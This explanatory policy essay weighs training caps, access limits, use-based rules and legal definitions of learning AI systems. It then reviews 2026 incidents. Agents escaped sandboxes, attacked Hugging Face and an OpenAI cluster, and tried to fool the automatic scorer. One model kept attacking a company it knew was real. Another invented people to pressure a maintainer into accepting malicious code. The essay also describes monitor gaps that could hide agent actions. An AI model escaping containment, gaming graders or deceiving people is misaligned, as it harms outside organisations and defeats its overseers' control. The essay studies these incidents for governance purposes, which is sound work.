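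Computing power is a crude precursor of harm, and a limit on it would give companies a reason to design models that stay just below the limit. Dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to new computers or acquire money, are closer to the actual harm. But testers can look for these abilities only after some training, and Barnett argues that it may be too late by then. Supporters of access limits can also use the argument for regulating precursors, since an inspector can find a network cable or a motor before anyone gets hurt.

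### What access limits add to a training cap

A training cap does not prevent harmful uses of a legal model. Under the MIRI agreement, a hospital could connect a frozen model from 2025, or a small model trained with less than 10²² operations, to its boiler and remove every safeguard. Someone has to restrict what these systems control, and the agreement leaves that to other laws.

The argument about copies is also weaker against limits built into the equipment. The boiler's heat-sensitive switch works whether the command comes from the hospital's own system or from a stolen model running elsewhere. But such limits fail when the thief supplies the equipment. If a model gives expert help with a biological weapon, an interlock in a hospital cannot stop the thief from following its instructions in a private laboratory. Preventing the training or the theft protects better against that kind of harm.

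Access limits are also more practical, because a hospital can adopt them this week without anyone else's agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their treaty. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Governments could use both approaches. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers a system in which developers need approval at three points: before training, before releasing a model's parameters, and before letting customers use the model over a network. Developers would have to present a safety case before development began. The paper also predicts that they would need to isolate the model and protect it against theft. Isolation would protect the world from the model during testing and make the model harder to steal. Barnett suggests that governments encourage companies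 to rent computing power remotely rather than buy chips, which would keep the hardware where inspectors could find it.

### Judging a system by its use

Suppose a frozen language model runs on an office computer with no network connection and sorts documents into two piles. A film magazine uses it to separate positive reviews from negative ones, an employer to shortlist applicants, and a hospital to pick out urgent referral letters. The model's parameters and access properties are the same in all three places. A mistake would give the magazine a slightly wrong statistic, but at the employer an applicant could miss out on a job, and at the hospital a patient could die.

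Every access rule in the earlier tables would treat these three systems alike. Such rules can also restrict systems that pose little danger. A toy robot with a camera, small motors, a wireless link and the ability to learn has all four properties, though it could hardly injure anyone. Under a law based on use, the regulator can leave the toy and the magazine alone and concentrate on the hospital and the employer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice as areas where AI systems affect people's life chances.

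Mueller (2024), of the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a broader objection to technical rules in *Rethinking AI Governance*. He thinks "AI" is a misleading name for a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. He argues that every problem people attribute to AI appeared earlier, as the internet and other kinds of computing developed, so he sees no clear line between governing AI and governing computing in general.

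The four limits illustrate his point, since actuators are devices, external connections are networks, sensor input is data and on-line learning is software. Mueller wants governments to consider how broad restrictions on computing would harm free expression, competition and experimentation. He also warns that some proposals would require extraordinary concentrations of power. The MIRI agreement, with its international control of chips and research, is the sort of plan he describes, although he wrote before it appeared.

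Mueller also rejects the main reason for a training cap. His *The Myth of AGI* attributes fears of artificial general intelligence to three related fallacies. In June 2026, the Internet Governance Project, which he directs, responded to a statement by the AI company Anthropic that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced development. The response, *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause*, argues that a global pause is not a viable way to govern AI and disputes that software able to improve itself would become autonomous and all-powerful.

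If Mueller is right about that, the strongest argument for acting before any harm occurs becomes much weaker, and governments can wait to see which uses cause trouble. If he is wrong, waiting could be disastrous. His point about definitions applies either way, because even somebody who fears superintelligence has to write a rule that separates dangerous systems from the rest of computing.

### Paying for injuries

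Liability law requires whoever is responsible for an injury to pay for it. The regulator does not need to list dangerous properties in advance, because the designer has a reason to look for them. Suppose an AI-controlled boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would do £5 million of damage. The expected cost is £5,000 a year, so an owner who must pay for the damage will want to fit a £2,000 safety switch. A toy maker would not need such a switch under the same law, because a toy is unlikely to do that much damage.

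This works only if the responsible company can pay. A company with £50 million in assets that causes £2 billion of damage can cover only 2.5% of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. Insurance can help with moderate losses, but no payment can make up for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Proving who caused an injury is also harder when a system has learned from many users, as in Wilf-Townsend's example of the insurance agent.

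Supporters of access limits also object to relying on rules about use because one system may have many uses. An office agent could sort invoices in the morning and order payments in the afternoon. Its owner can make that change by typing a sentence, and a regulator may never hear about it. But the agent can order payments only if somebody has given it access to the bank account, and an auditor can check that permission. Criminals will also ignore a rule about approved uses, but a missing permission may still stop them.

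A law can combine both ideas by setting stricter or looser access limits depending on the use. If a model helps to choose drug doses, the law could allow it to display a suggestion but forbid it to command the pump. A model can cause harm through the referral letters without an actuator, so the law could require a doctor to read any it marks as routine. As in Aguirre's proposal, strict liability could encourage safer designs, for example by applying to any owner who removes a safety switch.

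### Triggers in current law

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Act's transparency duties. These depend on what a system does, such as talking to people or producing synthetic images. The strictest duties for models depend mainly on the number of operations used in training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) puts the EU's threshold at 10²⁵ operations and the US one at 10²⁶. These are 10 and 100 times the level at which the MIRI agreement would prohibit training, although crossing them brings extra duties rather than a ban.

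The United States has also added a trigger based on release. According to Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, a law firm's note to its clients, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a 30-day preliminary government review of the most powerful models before their public release. Unlike an access limit, the review concerns who can use the model rather than which systems the model can reach. A model that a company used only for its own work would presumably escape the review, even if it had wide control over the company's computers.

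People disagree about how thresholds for computing power should change over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they should rise, so that they always cover just a few of the most advanced systems and regulation stays focused on the leading companies. MIRI would lower the threshold as training became more efficient, to try to keep a fixed level of capability out of everyone's reach.

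Computing power may also become a less useful measure. The model in *Meek Models* predicts that larger training runs will bring diminishing gains, so that cheaper models nearly catch up with the leaders. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that reasoning models perform better when they do more computation in use, which a training threshold does not count. It suggests that regulators may need to look more at capabilities, and says that rules for the most advanced models should complement rules on use rather than replace them. The California report mentions other possible triggers, including how well a model finds software vulnerabilities in tests and how many commercial users it has.

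None of these thresholds for models depends on what a system can move, reach or sense. A frozen model has the same training compute whether its owner keeps it in a sealed room or connects it to a power station. In the AI Act, that difference matters only under the separate rules on use, which list operating critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas.

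## Can a rule tell learning systems from fixed software?

A law that exempts fixed software needs a way to recognise it. A washing machine's control chip is easy to classify because it runs the same program for as long as the machine lasts. An AI assistant is harder to classify because its parameters can stay as the testers approved them while its notes, tools and saved conversations change every day.

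### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by where they store the effects of experience. Suppose a veterinary practice uses an AI assistant to write appointment letters, and on Monday a receptionist tells it that the practice now closes at noon on Fridays.

A frozen system handles each request separately, so its next letter may still offer three o'clock on Friday. With in-context learning, the correction stays in the conversation, and the letters are right until the receptionist starts a new session. With storage-based learning, the assistant writes the closing time in a file and looks it up in later sessions. With parameter-based learning, the correction changes the model's parameters, and the assistant can give the right time without looking it up.

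| Level | What the assistant keeps | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Ask the same questions before and after a week of use, and compare how often each answer comes up |
| In-context | The conversation so far | Read the transcript, then open a new session and confirm that the correction has gone |
| Storage-based | Notes, files or saved programs | Read the notes, delete one and ask again |
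| Parameter-based | Altered numbers in the model | Compare the parameters with the approved copy, then repeat the tests |

Comparing the parameters would show that the model had changed, but not how it now behaves.

This use of "frozen" is stricter than the usual one, which requires only that a model's parameters stay fixed. Nearly every chatbot can refer back to earlier messages, so a law that exempted only strictly frozen systems would exempt hardly any chatbots.

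In the paper's notation, a system has an internal state *z*, which includes the conversation, the stored memories and the parameters. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from the distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* never changes. A rule on learning therefore has to specify which parts of *z* may change, and for how long. It also has to account for how many people a change affects, because a system can keep separate memories or parameters for each user or update one shared copy for everyone.

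### How stored context changes behaviour

An agent can improve through memory alone. The one in *Memento-Skills* (2026) looks up a skill in a library, carries it out with a frozen model, and uses the result to revise the library. Its chance of taking action *a* in situation *s* is:

*π*(*a* | *s*, *M*) = Σ *μ*(*c* | *s*, *M*) × *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*)

Here *M* is the memory, *c* is one stored case, *μ* is the chance of retrieving that case, and *p* is the frozen model's chance of taking the action after reading it. Suppose a shop's assistant has one stored case and grants 20% of refund requests after reading it. It then stores a more generous case and grants 90% of requests after reading that one. If it retrieves the new case for 70% of requests and the old case for the other 30%, its overall refund rate rises to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 90% = 69%, although *p* has not changed.

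Memory can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a concern for cost, then set them tasks to which those traits did not apply. All eight models tested passed worse settings to their tools, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The 105 scenarios were a stress test, so these rates do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports a related effect on the reasoning models write out when giving advice. Saved details about the user shifted this reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model.

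Correcting an agent's most visible text may not reverse such a change. In Tallam's *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent began with a written self-description that favoured caution. Tallam edited it to favour quick, decisive answers and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's decisiveness on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 after the edit, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained (3.4 of the 5.0 points).

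The experiment was small and used only one model family. The parameters never changed, so deleting the memories would have restored the starting condition.

Memory doesn't always help, either. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents series of related jobs in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and the names change halfway through. The researchers compared each system's score with and without its history and called the difference its gain. The best system, which kept the whole conversation, achieved 25.4% of the gain available to it. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this test.

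### Gains from outside the model

The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. In the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a player has to work out the rules by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% when it could carry forward only notes that it chose to keep. At the same effort setting, it scored 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's result supports the finding.

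ARC Prize's testers could not see the preserved reasoning. An inspector who read only the visible transcript could therefore miss much of what a model carried forward, even within one session.

Goemans and colleagues call improvements that do not come from the underlying model "non-model gains". Inference gain comes from letting a model do more computation on each question. With one such technique, the small model Qwen3-4B performed as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. Systems gain comes from tools and other software around the model, and asset gain comes from resources the model's developer lacks, such as classified data.

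One objection is that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve, and many of the best-known demonstrations used leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain useful, but reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as easily accessible capabilities improve. They would add rules for companies that build systems on top of models, for the use of agents, and possibly for cloud providers.

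An improvement that comes from outside the model is not necessarily learning. A frozen model with a better debugger is more capable but has retained nothing from use. The position paper *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) proposes finding the source of an improvement by varying training, computation per decision, or the means of supplying information to the model, while holding the other two fixed. Persistent memory affects the information supplied, while online learning also affects training.

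### Notebooks and saved programs

A person can read the veterinary assistant's file of notes, but it may still be hard to inspect because agents often rewrite their notes to save space. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how repeated rewriting can turn a mild preference into a strong one. "Mrs Hall likes mornings" might become "Mrs Hall wants mornings" and eventually "never offer Mrs Hall an afternoon". The paper suggests keeping an unalterable record of the original events and regularly checking the notes against it. An inspector could use the same record to find out where a note came from.

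In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose that companies manage an assistant's memory like other sensitive data, with rules on what it may store, where each item came from and when it expires. They prefer memory to retraining for recent facts because memory is easier to correct.

These controls work less well if the notes are not text. In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, a pilot study with one model and one dataset, Jeong (2026) attached a bank of numbers to a frozen model and trained a small add-on. The bank then kept accumulating information during use, without further training. A person can't read such a bank as they would read notes, and a rule that defined parameters as the numbers set by training might not cover it.

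A frozen model can also write programs. In another of ARC Prize's trials, Astra could run code in a sandbox. For one game it wrote a maze solver, then added programs that handled combat and predicted how patrols would move. These programs gave the system rules that no tester had examined, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

Whether this counts as learning should depend on what happens to the programs afterwards. If the sandbox deletes them when the game ends, they affect only that session, but if the agent saves them for later games, they are a form of stored memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues put an agent that changes its own architecture at the same level as one that changes its parameters. An inspector would therefore need to know which folders the agent can write to and whether its software loads anything from them when it next starts.

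### Avoiding a rule by scheduling

A company could retrain its assistant every night on the day's conversations and release the new version automatically. Each version doesn't change while people use it, as with Cursor's coding agent, so the company could argue that its model never learns in use.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a provider's new versions from their levels because such releases don't adapt continuously and autonomously to experience. Automatic nightly releases do, so on their reasoning they should count as learning. By the end of a two-week evaluation, the version tested would be 14 releases old.

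A law could set a minimum interval between versions, but if the minimum were 30 days, a company could save up a month of learning and release it on day 31. A better criterion would be whether someone independent tests each new version before release and has the power to refuse it. An employee who approves a new version every night without examining it would not meet that condition.

A company could also avoid a rule on stored memory by never ending a session. Asawa and colleagues ran the agents Claude Code and Codex through each series of jobs in a single conversation, and the software condensed the history as it grew. A rule that exempts learning within a session must therefore either set a time limit or count a condensed history as stored memory.

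Ordinary programs can change overnight too. A web browser may download a security fix, but people wrote the fix, so the browser has not learned from its own experience. The distinction between updating and learning is less clear for an antivirus program if its maker automatically generates new detection rules from files reported by customers' copies. It would disappear if a coding agent read a program's crash reports, wrote the fixes and released them without human review. The legal test should therefore depend on how an update was produced as well as whether the program downloads one.

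### Splitting a system between two companies

Suppose the veterinary practice buys its assistant from one company and its client database from another. The assistant has fixed parameters and no storage of its own. The database is ordinary software that saves whatever text it receives. The assistant sends a summary to the database after each conversation and reads it back before the next one.

The assistant's maker can truthfully say that its product stores nothing, and the database company can say that it does not sell AI, yet together the two products keep a record of the Friday closing time for years. Similarly, one company could run a robot fleet while another runs its central learner.

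A rule could cover these arrangements by treating two products as one system whenever records from using one later change how the AI part behaves. The practice, or whoever connects the products, is probably best placed to tell a regulator about the link. The database company may not know an AI system is using its product.

This definition could become very broad, because almost any database can supply information to an AI system. The regulator should therefore apply the rule to the connection between the database and the AI system, so that it doesn't affect the database company's other customers.

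### A claim of learning inside an unchanged file

An inspector may not be able to detect learning by comparing a model's file with the approved copy. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) claim in *In-Cell Learning* that a model can learn while its released file stays the same. Their method uses the rounding in compressed models, which store each parameter as one of 16 codes and a scale that many parameters share.

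Suppose neighbouring codes stand for values 0.1 apart, so the code for 0.3 covers 0.25 to 0.35. Training may move the working value to 0.33, but it still rounds to the code for 0.3. The new learning goes into a separate file of small adjustments, which the operator adds to the released values when running the model and can remove to restore the original.

In tests on published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. The researchers confirmed beforehand that six of the models lacked the facts, but did not check the three largest. The stored codes were unchanged for every parameter the method covered.

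When an eight-billion-parameter model learned six tasks in turn, it kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But the share of new material it learned fell as the series went on, from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other. The room for adjustments also runs out, and the operator then has to issue a new file with different codes.

The researchers reported these results themselves in a technical report, and other groups need to repeat them. The researchers also chose the material for the experiments, so the results do not show a model learning from its users by itself. Liu and colleagues say that the running model behaves differently from the released one, and they do not claim that the original tests remain valid for it.

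The loophole doesn't depend on that method, because engineers can already leave a released file unchanged and load a small add-on with extra parameters beside it. A rule on parameters should therefore cover every number that the running system uses, wherever the operator stores it.

### Three legal tests

A legislator could define a learning system by changed parameters, changed behaviour or retained experience. The table applies each test to the cases above.

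| Case | Changed parameters | Changed behaviour | Retained experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that saves its files | No | No | Only if any saved data count |
| Ordinary program with updates written by people | No | Often | No |
| Frozen model with a growing notebook | No | Usually | Yes |
| Frozen model that saves its own programs | No | Usually | Yes |
| Nightly retraining on users' conversations | Yes | Usually | Yes |
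| Assistant and memory from two companies | No | Usually | Yes, if the rule covers the connection |
| Adjustments beside an unchanged file | Yes, if the inspector checks the running model | Usually | Only if the material comes from use |

Checking whether a system's parameters have changed is the easiest test to apply. An inspector who has the approved parameters and access to the running system can compare the two by computer. Ordinary programs pass because they have no trained parameters. However, the test misses learning stored in notebooks and saved programs, and would encourage companies to move learning there. A new version that people have carefully tested would also fail, unless the law exempts approved updates.

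Testing whether a system's behaviour has changed covers learning by any method. Abbas and colleagues propose measuring the share of requests for which two versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If 30 of 1,000 test requests produce a different outcome, the drift is 3%. The inspector needs both versions and a fixed set of requests. Some of the difference may be due to chance, so the inspector should also run the old version twice to see how often its own outcomes differ.

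This measure misses a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, because both count as answers. It also misses any change that the chosen requests do not reveal. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, so tests of one user's copy may be a poor guide to another's. Ordinary programs could also be mistaken for learning systems, since a tax program should give different answers after tax rates change.

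An inspector can test for retained experience by comparing a system with and without its history, as Asawa and colleagues did. The law should count changes for the worse as well as for the better, because memories made agents worse in Dabas and colleagues' experiment. This test covers notebooks, saved programs and learned parameters, but misses improvements that don't come from use, such as a better tool supplied by the developer. The inspector must be able to remove the history from a test copy and needs access to every place the system stores it, including other companies' databases, though some of those records may be private.

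A rule that covers any software that retains experience would, taken literally, also cover an address book. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a system has to keep what it gained, revise it when the world changes and apply it to new tasks. An address book doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't apply old entries to new tasks. But an agent that has learned one dangerous habit might not meet it either, so the standard may be too demanding for a safety rule.

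Of the three tests, the one for changed parameters best protects ordinary programs, but it leaves the widest gap for agents. A law could narrow the gap by applying the test of retained experience only to systems that contain a trained model. Spreadsheets, browsers and plain databases would remain exempt, as would a frozen chatbot that kept nothing between sessions. An agent that keeps notes between sessions would be covered even if its parameters never changed. A junk-mail filter that learns from its owner's corrections would also be covered, so legislators would need an exemption for low-risk uses if they wanted to spare it.

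## Do the limits hold around capable systems?

Even a precise government definition of an external connection protects nobody if AI systems reach the internet anyway. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed cases in which agents used a connection in ways nobody had authorised. In some cases the agents had overcome a limit, and in others somebody had set the limit up wrongly or deliberately left it off. The difference matters to a regulator because an inspector can find a badly configured limit before anyone gets hurt, but a limit that only a very capable agent can overcome may pass inspection.

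### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case occurred in ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that were meant to block internet access and communication between agents. The agents got around both restrictions by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. From 11 July 2026 they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of machines and obtained some private data. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

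OpenAI let three researchers examine the agents' records, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, but OpenAI's scorer did not contain the check they were trying to defeat.

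Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in.

OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations, which developers normally run on a frozen model, but it doesn't explicitly say in its post that the parameters stayed fixed. During training runs in May and June, agents had already reached the internet and left messages for one another without permission. OpenAI reviewed one of those runs and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. Freezing the model after training would have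 preserved these behaviours.

The agents also shared discoveries on a message board, so one could continue where another had stopped. The board preserved what they had learned, even if no model parameters changed in July.

The sandboxes were still connected to other computers at OpenAI, so they were closer to the firewall with a list of approved destinations than to a machine with no network cable. The incident provides little evidence of how well complete disconnection would have worked.

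People had chances to intervene. A team at OpenAI noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had not run its usual monitors on these evaluations. The company estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

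### Anthropic's open path

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The test environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment, although the instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access.

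The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company's systems were real, but it did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It considered whether it was on the real internet, then wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
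- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The last of these was the newest model. Anthropic sees some sign that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Even the newest model stopped only after it had broken in, so a closed connection was still needed to prevent the break-in.

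Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not report how many of the runs had the faulty setup, so this rate does not measure how often a model with an open connection will attack something real.

Getting past this limit took no ingenuity because the limit was not in place. Trying to make a connection from inside the system, a simple check suggested by Lee and colleagues' claim about network access, would probably have revealed the mistake. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

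### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI was comparing two simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It left the agents' internet access on so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as testers often do to find out what a model can do.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

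Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The percentages could therefore be quite different if AISI repeated the test with each agent properly separated.

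In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. Agents also went out of scope when the instructions were correct, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour. OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

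The sandbox that separated the agents from AISI's own computers did hold, but no agent tried to break out of it, so this is weak evidence of its strength. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and its main failure was not reviewing that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### The September incident and the pause

After the July attack, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and network controls. On 20 September, an agent in a training run still contacted a public chatbot and asked it for help with a search task, although OpenAI had intended the agent to have only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's explanation that its network restrictions had a gap. The agent found the gap after failing to reach the chatbot directly, so the limit was misconfigured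 and the agent also worked around it.

The damage was trivial compared with July's, but the incident is a useful test of OpenAI's safety case. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. An alert did reach a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, which is too slow to contain an agent that works in seconds.

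OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had taken a similar step straight after the July incident, when it paused research-cluster runs that could execute code. Both pauses depended partly on what a model could do with tools, so they could cover frozen models as well as those in training.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, with internet access barred. Before restarting, it had teams of its own agents attack the new defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had found. The company says it found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. This doesn't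 rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

METR and Redwood Research published further findings on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups' pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

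### The four properties in each case

The table lists OpenAI's May and June training runs separately from the July evaluations because the model was still learning during the runs. None of the agents had cameras or instruments, so the answer on sensor input again depends on whether live web data counts.

| Case | Actuators | External connection | Sensor input | Parameters changing at the time | State of the limit |
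|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training runs, May–June | No | Yes, against OpenAI's intention | Doubtful | Yes, in training | Overcome |
| OpenAI evaluations, July | No | Yes, against OpenAI's intention | Doubtful | No change reported | Overcome |
| Anthropic evaluations, from April | No | Yes, by mistake | Doubtful | No change reported | Misconfigured |
| AISI evaluation, July | No | Yes, by choice | Doubtful | No change reported | Absent |
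| OpenAI training run, September | No | Yes, against OpenAI's intention | Doubtful | Yes, in training | Misconfigured, then overcome |

Neither the "all four" rule nor the European Parliament's criteria for smart robots would have covered any of these cases, because none of the agents had an actuator.

A rule that applies only to on-line learning would probably have missed the July attack, Anthropic's incidents and AISI's runs. All of them happened during evaluations, and none of the three organisations reports that a model's parameters were changing. The two training cases are less clear, because the parameters were changing, but in a developer's training run before release, which a legislator might not regard as "use". If training with access to tools did count as use, "learning plus any other property" would cover both.

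A threshold of two properties would cover every row if live web data counts as sensor input. Otherwise, it would miss the three evaluations, whose agents had only one property, a connection. A threshold of three could cover only the training runs, and only under the broadest definitions of both learning and sensor input.

An external connection is the only property that all five rows share, which supports the case for restricting access first. But a rule triggered by connections would also have been hard to apply, because OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their agents had no connection. A registration form would have listed the systems in the July attack and in Anthropic's evaluations as having none of the four properties, and those in OpenAI's training runs as having at most learning. A law could close this gap by treating a system as connected until an independent tester had tested its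 isolation. The testers would need agents at least as capable as the ones being isolated, and would have to repeat the test when a stronger model arrived.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two might also have allowed AISI's test. The agents read untrustworthy material on the open web and could communicate externally, but if the designer counted only AISI's own data and computers as sensitive, the agents had just two of the rule's three properties. The people at risk were strangers who maintained public software, and the rule would have applied only if the designer had counted their projects as sensitive too. This is very close to Willison's objection about the public forum.

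Nor would a rule that begins at public release have helped, since every case arose in training or testing.

### Barriers that held

These cases don't show how often isolation fails, because nobody publishes a list of the barriers that worked. If five test environments failed in a year, the failure rate would be 0.5% if developers ran 1,000 comparable environments and 25% if they ran 20, but the published reports would be the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industrial operators record near-misses as well as accidents. Similar records for AI would need to include the attempts that barriers stopped and the number of runs in which no agent tried to get past one.

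The published cases probably leave out some failures too. The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That figure doesn't show how many separate incidents there were or how serious they were.

Most of the evidence comes from organisations investigating themselves. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw over a thousand complete transcripts, but they had only six days on its premises and did not examine the earlier training incidents or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removals that were important to their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent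 root cause investigations* lists some of the questions these investigations should answer, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The July cases also happened under unusual conditions, because testers had asked the agents to hack something and had removed some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An ordinary office agent may therefore be much less likely to test its limits, though anyone who stole a model could run it without those safeguards.

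The record shows that software barriers around connected computers can fail. It includes no case involving a motor, a valve or a hardware interlock, so we can't use it to estimate how often a heat-sensitive switch on a boiler would fail.

### The computability argument

Some people argue on mathematical grounds that containment must fail, regardless of its record. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

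The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the procedure to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if the procedure predicted that it would run for ever, and run for ever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, so the procedure would be wrong either way.

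The step from stopping to harm is short:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can always tell whether a program will hurt people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in a harmless simulation. If *T* stops, the new program then does something harmful.
3. The new program hurts people if, and only if, *T* stops on *I*.
4. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops. Since this would work for any *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

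This rules out a perfect universal checker, but a particular barrier doesn't need one. An operator can use a checker that clears only the programs it can prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs, which is a real drawback, but it need never clear a harmful one. For simple devices, even a complete check may be possible. A control chip with 16 bits of memory and no outside input has only 65,536 possible states, so if it has not stopped after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will run forever. This method is impractical for a large model, because even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

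Many barriers also work even if no one can predict what a program will do. For example, an engineer can test the boiler's heat-sensitive switch without knowing whether the program that controls the burner would ever stop running.

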